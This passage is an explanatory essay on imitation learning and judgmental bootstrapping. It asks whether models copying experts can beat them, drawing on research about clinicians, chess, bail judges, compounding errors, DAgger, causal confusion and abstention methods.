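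Experimental results differ on how much harm selective feedback does. *Living and Learning* describes two experiments with a recruitment task and argues that people form their beliefs from the cases they see and can't adjust for the ones they don't, even when their own decisions determined which cases they saw. Larrick and Feiler describe a similar error in ordering stock. When a product sells out, a shop manager can't see how many more customers would have bought it. People in this position underestimate demand, even when they have training in supply chains and a financial reason to be accurate.

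*Constructivist Coding*, however, reports that people performed no worse after selective feedback. They seemed to reconstruct their experience using general knowledge of the task instead of just remembering the outcomes they saw. This should work well if that knowledge is sound, but Manager B would fill in the missing results with failures and become even more confident.

Many jobs combine kind and wicked environments. Kahneman and Klein use the term fractionated expertise for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks but not at others. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. Financial analysts may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but very little on their long-term ones. Kahneman thinks that success with short-term judgements makes professionals overconfident about long-term ones. A model trained to imitate such an analyst would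 copy both kinds of judgement, and the demonstrations would not show which kind deserved the analyst's confidence.

### What professionals receive and clones do not

Professionals also learn a great deal by imitation and instruction. Like the Arctic hunters who copy their elders, they benefit from outcomes they never saw. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they treat anyone. On hospital rounds, the students practise applying this knowledge to patients while a senior doctor corrects them.

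The senior doctor's correction is an expert opinion, usually given before anyone knows how the patient will do. In that respect it resembles behavioural cloning, where each of the expert's recorded decisions corrects the model's prediction. Both methods can also pass on a mistake that the whole profession makes, as happened when doctors taught one another for centuries that bloodletting worked.

Instruction can convey things that imitation alone would miss. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could recognise dangerous infections in newborn babies before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how they did it until researchers questioned them closely about particular cases. The researchers compiled a list of warning signs from their answers, some of them new to medicine and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. They then used the list to teach new nurses in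 a course what older colleagues had learned over years of practice.

A clone gets far more practice than any student and a clear correction after every prediction. Whether this is an ideal learning environment depends on what the clone is for. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, quotes a later account by Hogarth and two colleagues that distinguishes the setting in which people acquire information from the setting in which they apply it. An environment is kind when the two match closely and wicked when they do not. A diagnostic clone learns in a kind environment if its users want to predict the doctor's next chart entry, but in a wicked one if they want to know what is wrong with the patient.

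Professionals also see the results of their own decisions, including mistakes that their teachers would never have made. A junior doctor who habitually confuses two similar rashes will eventually see a patient come back after getting the wrong treatment. A clone may also make errors that no expert makes, but it can't learn from the results if its training ends before it starts work.

Even a complete record of outcomes would leave out some of the events that professionals learn from. If a doctor prescribes ten times the correct dose and a pharmacist notices and calls to check, the patient comes to no harm, and the case looks like a success in a database of outcomes. But the doctor has learned how easily that mistake can happen, and will probably be less confident the next time.

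Blame may affect confidence as well. Kahneman and Klein think people are more aware of the limits of their expertise in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Engineers and weather forecasters, for example, tend to refuse questions outside their field. The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence than those Kahneman studied, and they suggest personal risk may be part of the reason. But blame can also distort judgement if it falls more heavily on one kind of error. Patients usually find out if their doctor missed a cancer, and they may sue, but someone who took antibiotics for a virus will probably recover and thank the doctor.

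## Whether a copy can judge better than the expert it copied

From the 1960s onwards, psychologists found that a copy of an expert can judge better than the expert. They fitted simple formulas to the judgements of clinicians and other professionals, without using any information about who turned out to be right, and the formulas often predicted the truth more accurately than the professionals did. Replacing the judge with such a formula, or model of the judge, is known as judgmental bootstrapping. These findings are the oldest evidence for the view that copying is enough, without outcome feedback.

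The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who reads the same file on two different days may rate it differently because of tiredness, boredom or distraction. This variation has nothing to do with the patient, so it makes the ratings less accurate. A formula avoids this source of error because it gives the same file the same rating every time.

### The lens model equation

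How much a copy gains depends on a few quantities that researchers can measure separately. The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, describes a judge who uses several cues to predict an outcome. An admissions officer, for example, might use test scores and school grades to predict how well applicants will do at university. Researchers fit two weighted sums of the cues to the same cases, one to predict the officer's ratings and the other to predict the students' actual results.

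The judge's accuracy, r_a, is the correlation between the ratings and the results. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means there is no relationship. The lens model equation splits it into parts:

r_a = G × R_s × R_e + C × √(1 − R_s²) × √(1 − R_e²)

- R_e is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them. It measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues.
- R_s is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula fitted to them. It measures how consistently the judge follows a weighted sum.
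- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It measures how well the judge's weights match the right ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge knows something useful that the formula can't express, such as a telling combination of cues or a fact missing from the record.

The formula fitted to the judge is perfectly consistent, so R_s becomes 1 and the second term disappears. Its accuracy is G × R_e, and the gain from replacing the judge is

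Δ = G × R_e − r_a

Suppose G = 0.9, R_e = 0.8 and R_s = 0.75. If C = 0, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.54 and the formula's is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, a gain of 0.18. If C = 0.3, the second term raises the judge's accuracy by about 0.12, to 0.66, and the gain shrinks to 0.06. Once C exceeds about 0.45, the judge is more accurate than the formula.

The copy therefore removes the expert's inconsistency but loses whatever the formula can't express. The surgeon who operated because of unrecorded tenderness would have a very high C, and a formula fitted to the charts would judge much worse than the surgeon. A neural network can represent complicated combinations of cues, so it should lose less than a weighted sum does, but it can't recover unrecorded facts.

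### Psychologists and the formulas fitted to them

The classic test is *Man Versus Model of Man*, by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg (1970). He used data on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated each patient from least to most psychotic, seeing only the patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, then compared both the ratings and the formula's predictions with the diagnoses.

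The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula. Twenty-five of the 29 formulas did better than their psychologist, and none did much worse. The result mostly held for new patients: when Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

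The gain was small because the psychologists lost more accuracy by giving the scales the wrong weights than by being inconsistent, and the formulas kept those weights. On average, R_s was 0.77, R_e was 0.46 and G was 0.68. The best possible weights would have had an accuracy of 0.46, but the psychologists' own weights, applied with perfect consistency, had an accuracy of 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Copying therefore recovered 0.03 of the 0.18 gap between the typical psychologist and the best weights, and the wrong weights accounted for the other 0.15. A simple formula based on actual diagnoses, which adds three of the scales and subtracts two others, had an accuracy of 0.44.

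Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser (1965) that if judges share a misconception about how useful a piece of information is, a model of their judgements will reproduce the error.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave an accuracy of 0.35, which was better than modelling a typical one of them. Fitting a formula to the averaged ratings lowered the accuracy slightly, to 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled out most of the inconsistency, so the formula had little left to remove and still lost some of what the psychologists knew. At one of the seven sites, the typical psychologist was also more accurate than the formula fitted to their own ratings, by 0.07, and C was higher there than at any other site.

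A weighted sum fitted to a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person, even when the true rule is not a weighted sum. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson (1961) in which people learned to judge figures that varied in size, shape and colour. The experimenters chose a rule in which these cues interacted. After long training with feedback, one person's judgements correlated 0.84 with the right answers, while a weighted sum fitted to those judgements correlated 0.89.

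### The size of the gain

Later reviews found that models of the judge are usually more accurate than the judge, but that they help experts much less than novices. Across the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, people had an average accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.64 for the formulas fitted to them. The average gain was 0.11 for novices and only 0.01 for experts. C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, so experts seem to use more information that the formulas leave out. The gain was also smaller when people had to find or infer the values of the cues themselves, and when they had a chance to learn the task. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated these gains from the equation, and they note that a proper test would use new cases.

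Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, reviewed 35 studies covering 52 tasks. They excluded studies that gave people feedback, because they think professionals rarely get it. On average, the formulas were more accurate than the people they copied by 0.07 overall, 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, with an uncertainty range of −0.07 to 0.10 for experts. In 10 of the tasks, the formula was no better than the person. The formulas did worst in a study where clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests, scoring 0.14 to 0.19 lower than the people they copied. In four weather forecasting tasks, the formulas were exactly as accurate as the forecasters.

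When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and other flaws in the studies, their estimate of the gain rose to 0.23, and experts now appeared to benefit more than novices. They note that this analysis covered fewer tasks and is not directly comparable with the first. Because the two analyses gave opposite results on whether experts or novices gain more, neither answer has strong support. The safest reading is that a formula usually matches an expert and sometimes does slightly better. That could still be valuable, because using a formula costs much less than paying for an expert's time.

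Some of the gain may have little to do with the expert's knowledge. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a committee that chose graduate students. Its ratings correlated 0.19 with the teaching staff's later ratings of the students. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college reached 0.48. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann, modelling the committee's own judgements gained 0.06, which would bring it to about 0.25. Equal weights therefore did much better than the committee's weights, even with the committee's inconsistency removed. Somebody still had to know that these three cues matter and that higher grades are a good sign, but that is a small part of what an expert is supposed to contribute.

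### Predictions where outcome data are missing

The studies above had outcomes to check the formulas against, but people are most likely to need a model of the judge when they have no outcomes. In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment designed to imitate that situation. They preregistered their analyses and recruited 1,440 Americans online to estimate, without feedback, the average high temperature in three cities for each month of the year. One city was in the United States (the "kind" level), one was elsewhere in the northern hemisphere ("challenging"), and one was in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed ("wicked").

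Half of the participants worked alone. The others first chose a large American city and saw a curve of its temperatures, which they could use as a starting point. This condition represents an expert who must adapt a model of a familiar setting to a new one. Hardy and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each participant's 12 estimates for a city and used it in place of the estimates. The table gives the average errors in degrees Fahrenheit, and its last row shows the combined benefit of the American curve and the fitted one.

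| | American city | Northern city abroad | Southern city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error without help | 14.5 | 15.9 | 17.9 |
| Error with an American city's curve | 9.7 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Reduction from both methods together | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

Seeing another city's temperatures helped most with American cities, and fitting a curve helped most with southern ones. For participants who had seen an American city, the fitted curve made no clear difference to the American estimates but reduced the error on southern cities by about another 1.3 degrees. Averaged over all the cities, curve fitting reduced the error by 0.75 degrees (about 5%) for people working alone and by 0.63 degrees for the others.

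This experiment is useful because it measured the size of the errors instead of a correlation, so an estimate that was 10 degrees too high all year counted as wrong. It also shows that modelling can help people who know little about the subject and never find out how they did. However, the participants were not experts, and temperature is an unusually easy subject for this method because anyone fitting the curve already knows that temperatures change gradually over the year. Replacing each month's estimate with the average of the estimates for the two adjacent months worked about as well as fitting the curve.

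Some of the improvement for southern cities could come from making mistaken estimates less extreme, rather than from recovering what the participants knew. Both methods tend to flatten the curve, and a flatter curve is less wrong when a participant has put Sydney's summer in July. Hardy and colleagues also tested each curve on the same 12 months it was fitted to, and did not test whether a model of somebody's estimates for one city would work for another.

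### Better ranking with the same bias

Most of the other studies measured correlation, which ignores a constant error and so leaves open the question that matters most for calibration.

Suppose half of a doctor's patients have a 10% risk of pneumonia and the other half have a 50% risk. The doctor overstates both risks by 20 points on average, and each estimate falls at random 25 points above or below the doctor's average for that kind of patient. A model fitted to many of these estimates learns the averages, 30% and 70%.

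| True risk | The doctor's estimates | The model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% or 55% | 30% |
| 50% | 45% or 95% | 70% |

If we pick one patient from each group, the doctor gives the patient from the sicker group the higher risk three times out of four, and the model does so every time. The correlation with the true risk is about 0.62 for the doctor and 1 for the model. The model is perfect by the standard of the studies above, but it overstates the risk by 20 points on average, as the doctor does, and only half of the patients to whom it gives a 70% risk have pneumonia.

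The model's probabilities are still better than the doctor's. Its average Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.27 for the doctor and 0.17 for somebody who knew the true risks. Random variation makes some of the doctor's estimates far too extreme (half of the patients given a 95% risk are healthy), and the model removes the overconfidence this causes. It keeps the overconfidence that is the same from day to day, and fitting it to more of the doctor's estimates would not remove it.

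Researchers usually fit these formulas by least squares, which chooses the weights that minimise the squared differences between the formula's predictions and the judge's estimates. When the formula includes a constant, as it normally does, its average prediction on the cases used to fit it equals the judge's average. The American practitioners surveyed by Morgan and colleagues typically put the chance of pneumonia at 80% before the X-ray, so a formula fitted to their estimates would start from a similar figure.

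The older studies could not have detected this kind of error. Goldberg chose correlation partly so that the psychologists' differing beliefs about how common psychosis was would not affect his comparison. The psychologists also had to fit their ratings to a fixed bell-shaped distribution, so one who thought nearly all the patients were psychotic could not say so. These choices were sensible for a study of who ranks patients best, but they mean that Goldberg's results, like the correlations in the two reviews, are evidence that a copy can discriminate better than its expert, not that it is better calibrated.

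### Chess players and the majority vote

The same effect appears in machine learning. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained each network only on games by players up to a certain rating, a measure of playing strength. The game records included results, but the training did not reward winning moves, and nobody gave the networks the rules.

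The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, so they could beat most of the people they had learned from. The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses from its own probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move with the probability it has assigned to that move. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable move.

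Suppose five players face the same position. Two of them find the best move, and the other three each make a different mistake. A clone of the group gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 20%. If it samples at a temperature of 1, it will play the best move 40% of the time, as often as the players did. At a temperature near zero, it will play the best move almost every time. Lowering the temperature in effect takes a vote among the players, and the best move wins because the players who miss it make different mistakes.

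Zhang and colleagues prove that if every expert contributes equally in every situation, a clone that reproduces the group's probabilities exactly can't do better than the best expert, because its average payoff is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature can make the clone better than the best expert, but only if the group's most common choice is better than the best expert's. If three of the five players had fallen for the same trap, the low-temperature clone would have fallen for it every time.

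The details of the experiment fit this explanation. Compared with ordinary sampling, a low temperature raised the first network's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and much of the gain came from a few positions where a mistake would have sharply reduced that chance. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. The stronger players' moves also varied less in common positions, which leaves less for a vote to correct. The researchers caution that their results show that a clone can remove errors, but give no evidence that it can find ideas beyond its teachers.

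Low-temperature sampling improves a clone's moves but can make its stated confidence less accurate. Suppose doctors write "90% sure" beside 60% of a certain kind of diagnosis and "70% sure" beside the other 40%. A low-temperature clone will write "90% sure" every time. If 70% of these diagnoses are correct, the clone has removed the variation but settled on the wrong figure, and it is more overconfident than the doctors were on average. A developer could avoid this by averaging the stated figures, but the result, 82%, is still too high.

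### Bail judges

In a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, based partly on the risk that the defendant won't return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied these decisions in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained one algorithm to predict what defendants would do, then used the same approach to predict what judges would decide.

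The second algorithm is a model of the judge. It learns how judges respond to the recorded facts of a case, so it leaves out the part of their decisions that those facts don't explain. That part might reflect useful private knowledge, like the surgeon's examination. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study, gives the defendant's demeanour as an example of something beyond the basic information that can influence a judge. But Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that a major problem seemed to be judges treating such noise as a meaningful signal, and a model of the judge would help with this because it leaves the noise out.

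A copy would not help with mistakes that judges make consistently. In a later paper, Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, distinguishes between inconsistency, where the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day, and systematic errors that better predictions could have identified in advance, where judges release many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. An algorithm trained on the judges' decisions would reduce the inconsistency. But it would learn to repeat the systematic errors that follow from facts in the file, whereas an algorithm trained on who returned to court could learn that the defendants judges mistakenly released were high-risk.

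Outcomes are also needed to tell whether a judge's departures from the model are errors or good use of private information. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied a test for this to the New York data. The test counts a judge as making systematic mistakes only if the decisions don't fit those of someone who has their own aims and predicts accurately from the recorded facts and some private information. This gives judges the benefit of the doubt about what they saw in court, but it still requires records of which released defendants came back. Those records are incomplete because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned, just as a manager can't observe how rejected job applicants would have performed.

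## What happens to copied judgement in new situations

The formulas and chess networks that outperformed their experts were judging cases much like the ones they had learned from. A clone at work may meet unfamiliar cases, either because its own mistakes lead to them or because the situation is new from the start. For example, a self-driving car may drift onto the verge, where the careful drivers in its training data never went, or a child may arrive at a clinic whose records cover only adults. An expert can often fix the drifting by showing the clone how to get back on the road, but the clinic's records don't show how an expert would judge the child's case.

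### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Suppose a clone sets a hospital patient's insulin dose every hour, and picks the wrong dose 1% of the time in situations that arise under the expert's care. A wrong dose changes the patient's blood sugar, which may put the patient in a state that the expert's patients were never in. In a bad case, the clone then gets every later dose wrong as well.

Let ε be the error rate per step and T the number of steps. The chance that the clone has made a mistake by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which is at most tε. Adding this up over all the steps limits the expected number of wrong ones:

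wrong steps ≤ ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2

The insulin clone gives an average of about 2.0 wrong doses in 20 hours and 7.2 in 40 hours. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4.

The loss is higher still if the mistakes come early. If ε is the error rate averaged over the run and all the mistakes fall on the first step, that step goes wrong with probability Tε. A mistake there ruins all T steps, so the expected loss is T²ε. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the extra loss can't exceed T²ε if the loss on a single step is at most 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that in some problems it grows with the square of T. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues is consistent with this because it depends on the chance of a departure anywhere in the run, which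 can be T times the error rate per step.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The clone first trains on the expert's runs. Then it acts by itself, and the expert says what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. The clone retrains on all the earlier data plus these answers, and the cycle repeats. The data soon include the situations that the clone's mistakes lead to, along with the expert's way out of them.

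How much this helps depends on a quantity u, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine a run in which the expert makes every decision, and hand the decisions over to the clone one at a time. Each handover adds at most uε to the expected cost, so the total is

extra cost ≤ uTε

where ε is now the error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches. If an expert can always undo a wrong insulin dose within three hours, u is about 3. A clone that is still wrong only 1% of the time in this wider range of situations would then cost at most 3 × 40 × 0.01 = 1.2 bad hours in 40. But if a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the limit is no better than before.

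In a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, a clone trained on a person's driving kept falling off, and more demonstration laps didn't help. The laps were so similar that they contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the clone often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger fixed this too, because the clone's own runs provided many examples of being stuck.

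The expert's answers are still demonstrations, so DAgger can't show whether the expert is right. But DAgger may help when the recorded expert makes random slips. According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), demonstrations alone guarantee only that the clone comes close to the expert with the slips included, even if the learner knows how often they happen. The paper recommends expert feedback on the learner's own runs instead.

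### How far better methods can go

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, asked whether a cleverer method could avoid the squared growth altogether. They considered problems with a limited number of possible situations, |S|, and a learner with N runs to learn from. For any method, they found, there is a problem on which it falls short of the expert by at least the order of

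|S| × T² / N

This is true even if the learner can query the expert throughout N runs of its own. Some situations will not come up in those runs, and when the learner first encounters one, it has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads. It has to choose arbitrarily, and in the hardest problems a wrong choice ruins the rest of the run. Plain cloning already achieves this rate, so DAgger does not improve on it in the worst case.

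The worst case may be rare. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning solves Ross and Bagnell's example of squared growth perfectly after one demonstration. In that example, Ross and Bagnell took the error rate as given and did not consider how many demonstrations a learner would need to reduce it. Foster and colleagues assume that a clone uses the same weights at every step, which also avoids the extra factor of T because what the clone learns at one step carries over to the others. Knowing in advance how the environment responds to each action reduces the shortfall by a factor of at least the square root of T.

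According to *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), how hard it is to imitate an expert depends on whether the model can represent the expert's behaviour and whether the demonstrations cover the states the model will reach.

| Regime | Can the model represent the expert? | Did the expert visit the clone's states? | Extra cost of cloning | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
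| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to zero with unlimited data | More demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Up to TCuε | A simulator |
| Hard | No | No | Up to T²ε | Asking the expert |

C is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the clone visits a state to how often the expert does. If a cloned car spends 10% of its time near the verge and the expert spent 0.5%, C is at least 20. Developers can use a simulator to see where the clone tends to go, then give more weight to the few demonstrations from there. This reduces the total error to the order of Tε without further help from the expert.

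Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real tasks belong to the Goldilocks regime, but they found that the popular test problems were easy and that plain cloning did very well on them. Good results on those problems are therefore weak evidence that a method will work in cars or hospitals. The need for a simulator is also a serious obstacle for clinical judgement, since nobody can simulate a patient's response to treatment as faithfully as a game simulates a kart.

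Robots have an additional difficulty because their actions are continuous. A clone can exactly match an expert's choice between two drugs, but it can only approximate an expert's steering. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small differences can grow exponentially. For example, if a deviation grows by half at every step, one millimetre becomes more than three metres after 20 steps.

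This can happen even if the expert moves smoothly and the machine settles down by itself after a disturbance. The proof uses two machines, each with an expert who keeps it steady but would destabilise the other one. The demonstrations are too few to show which machine the learner has. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any smooth, predictable policy that imitates them well will make one of the machines unstable. A more sophisticated training method doesn't help if it produces the same kind of policy from the same demonstrations.

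Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices in robotics prevent the exponential growth of errors. One is action chunking, in which the robot plans several movements at once and carries them out before looking again. This works on machines that settle by themselves, because the machine has time to settle before the clone reacts to its own small errors. Fairly short chunks are enough.

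If the machine is naturally unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's normal runs can prevent the clone's errors from growing exponentially in the worst case. Engineers can add small random disturbances to the expert's movements in some demonstrations and record the action the expert intended each time. The demonstrations then include the expert's recoveries, so nobody has to consult the expert again later. In a simulation of a running animal, this did about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. In medicine, it would mean deliberately giving patients slightly wrong doses and recording how the doctor corrects them, which no hospital would allow.

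### Cases outside the demonstrations

All these remedies assume that someone can demonstrate what to do in the missing situations or that the expert occasionally ran into them. Otherwise, the data may fit several rules that lead to different actions in those situations.

Suppose a clinic's records cover only adults who weigh more than 50 kilograms, and every one of them received 500 milligrams of a drug. The doctor may have been giving everybody 500 milligrams, or 10 milligrams per kilogram up to a maximum of 500. Both rules fit every patient in the records, and more records of such adults would not show which one the doctor used. For a child of 20 kilograms, the first rule gives 500 milligrams and the second gives 200. A preference for simple rules would favour the flat dose, which is dangerous for the child.

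The clone's confidence is as unconstrained as its choice. A clone that is certain of 500 milligrams for every adult has a log loss of zero, whatever probability it gives that dose for the child. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) makes the general point that if the expert's states in the new setting don't overlap with those in the old one, even infinitely many demonstrations can't determine what the expert would do. The doctor's reasons could indicate what dose the doctor would give the child. Written explanations similarly helped LeAct's model play with unfamiliar cards, although its error there remained high.

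### Cues that only accompany the decision

A situation can also be new in a less obvious way, when two things that always occurred together in the demonstrations no longer do. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When the clone drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian. A clone that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road, and drives better.

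Testing the clone on more of the expert's driving would not expose the problem, because the light is a good cue there too. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving simulator that compared clones with and without a record of the car's recent path. The clone with the record predicted unseen demonstrations better. But it drove about half as far, and on average it needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

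Their solution treats each cue as either a cause of the expert's action or not, so 10 cues give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of causes. They train one network that can act on any of these sets, then find the right set in one of two ways. They can ask the expert about the situations where the network's actions differ most between sets, which takes far fewer questions than DAgger. Or they can let the network drive with different sets and compare the rewards, which are a form of outcome feedback. Both methods give the learner information that the original demonstrations didn't contain.

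Spencer and colleagues dispute that this is a causal problem. The learner in these experiments can see everything that influenced the expert, so cloning would find the right rule given unlimited data covering every combination of cues. They think the clone relies on a cue that predicts well on the expert's runs but becomes unreliable once the clone's own actions affect it. They accept that a hidden cause would do harm even with unlimited data. They are probably right about the theory, but covering every combination is difficult. In recordings of a car, for example, the brake light and the reason for braking can be told apart only at the instant braking begins.

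Seven years later, researchers still have no general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes several versions of the problem, including driving clones that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that rely on the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. Each version has needed either its own fix or repeated questions to the expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one version works on another. For example, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses clones that repeat their previous action. Its method needs only recordings, but it works because the researchers knew in advance which cue was misleading.

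The Penn network may be prone to the same error, since much of its performance came from diagnoses already in the chart. This does no harm while clinicians write the charts. But if the network's suggestions were added to the charts, it could repeat a wrong diagnosis at the next visit because it had suggested that diagnosis before.

### A blurred view of the case

Sometimes the learner sees the cue the expert used, but only through an unreliable instrument. This is a milder form of hidden information, because the record contains something related to what the expert knew. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) studies what happens to clones when the instrument or the patients change.

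Suppose doctors find severe illness at the bedside in 60% of patients and treat those patients, but the record contains only a monitor's reading. In the hospital that supplies the training data, the monitor reads "high" for 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. In another hospital, the rate is the same for severe cases but 50% for mild ones.

| | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
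| Severe cases with a high reading, per 100 patients | 54 | 54 |
| Mild cases with a high reading, per 100 patients | 4 | 20 |
| Share of high readings that are severe | 93% | 73% |
| Clone's probability of treatment after a high reading | 93% | 93% |

The doctors follow the same rule in both hospitals. The clone was well calibrated about them in the first hospital but is 20 percentage points too confident in the second. More records from the training hospital would only reinforce its 93% estimate.

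Ignoring the monitor doesn't fully solve the problem either, because other recorded facts may be related to severity in one hospital but not in the other. Bo and Ghassami instead propose learning the action the expert would choose most often for a given recorded state if the hidden condition varied as it does in the whole population. Their method uses the noisy readings to estimate this action during training, but the finished policy doesn't use them, so a different monitor can't affect its choices. In tests on partly simulated data from hospital patients, the policy withstood such changes better than cloning did.

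The drawback of this robustness is that the policy in the example would treat everyone, including people with low readings, because 60% of patients need treatment. The robustness also depends on assumptions that can't be fully verified from the demonstrations. One is that earlier recorded states affect the expert's decision only through the current state and the hidden condition. If severe illness is less common in the new hospital, the right target also changes.

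### Stopping when the candidates disagree

If a clone can't learn from demonstrations how confident to be about the child, it might at least detect that it has no basis for a decision and abstain, handing the case to a person. This is easier than calibrating its confidence, because the clone only has to identify which cases its data settle.

Goel and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SeqRejectron. In its simplest form, it keeps every candidate policy that matches all the demonstrations, then chooses one to act and a few others to serve as validators. At each step, the algorithm compares the acting policy's choice with the validators' choices and stops the run at the first disagreement. If the flat-dose policy acts and the weight-based policy is a validator, the clone would treat any adult over 50 kilograms and stop when it reached the child.

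Using every remaining candidate as a validator would make the clone stop far too often, because in a large set there is nearly always one that disagrees. The validators also have to catch the right disagreements without anyone knowing which candidate is the expert. Suppose somebody drew the expert and 19 validators at random from the same pool. By symmetry, the expert would be the first of the 20 to disagree with the acting policy at most one time in 20. Goel and colleagues use game theory to extend this to any expert among the candidates. To limit late stops to 5%, 20 validators are enough, however long the runs are and however many candidates there are. (The full algorithm combines several such groups to make the result more reliable.)

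Choosing the validators requires records of the expert at work in the new setting, although these don't have to include the expert's actions. For a self-driving car, they could be dashcam videos from another city that show where good drivers went but not how they turned the wheel. The algorithm then comes with two guarantees:

- In the training setting, it rarely stops.
- In the new setting, it does almost as well as the expert up to the point where it stops.

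A policy could meet the guarantee for the new setting alone by always stopping, or the one for the training setting alone by never stopping. Meeting both takes a lot of data. With a million candidates, the simplest version of the formula requires about 2.1 million runs from each setting to keep both the stopping rate and the loss (as a share of the largest possible cost) below 10% with 95% confidence. Real problems may need far fewer runs, since the formula covers any change in how the environment responds.

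The experiments used only 30 demonstrations and an approximate version of the algorithm. When the algorithm stopped, the expert took over. The table shows how much of the gap between the ordinary clone and the expert this closed in the new setting.

| Task | What changed | Gap closed | Runs stopped in the training setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
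| Crazy Climber (Atari) | Harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway (Atari) | Harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders (Atari) | Harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walking | Motors at 40% strength | 51% | 1.6% |

These are good results for a clone that gets no feedback on its performance. But the careful choice of validators clearly mattered only in the pendulum task, and a random committee did about as well in the others. Whether the validators could disagree at all mattered more. In the walking task, ordinary retrained copies of the clone closed only 16% of the gap, while validators trained to disagree with it in the new setting closed 51%.

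The guarantees don't limit how often the clone stops in the new setting, and after a large change it might stop in nearly every run. They also assume that the records from the new setting exist, which may not be true before the clone is deployed there. Handing over to an expert partway through a run can also produce worse results than letting the clone continue, as a late handover did in a variant of Space Invaders.

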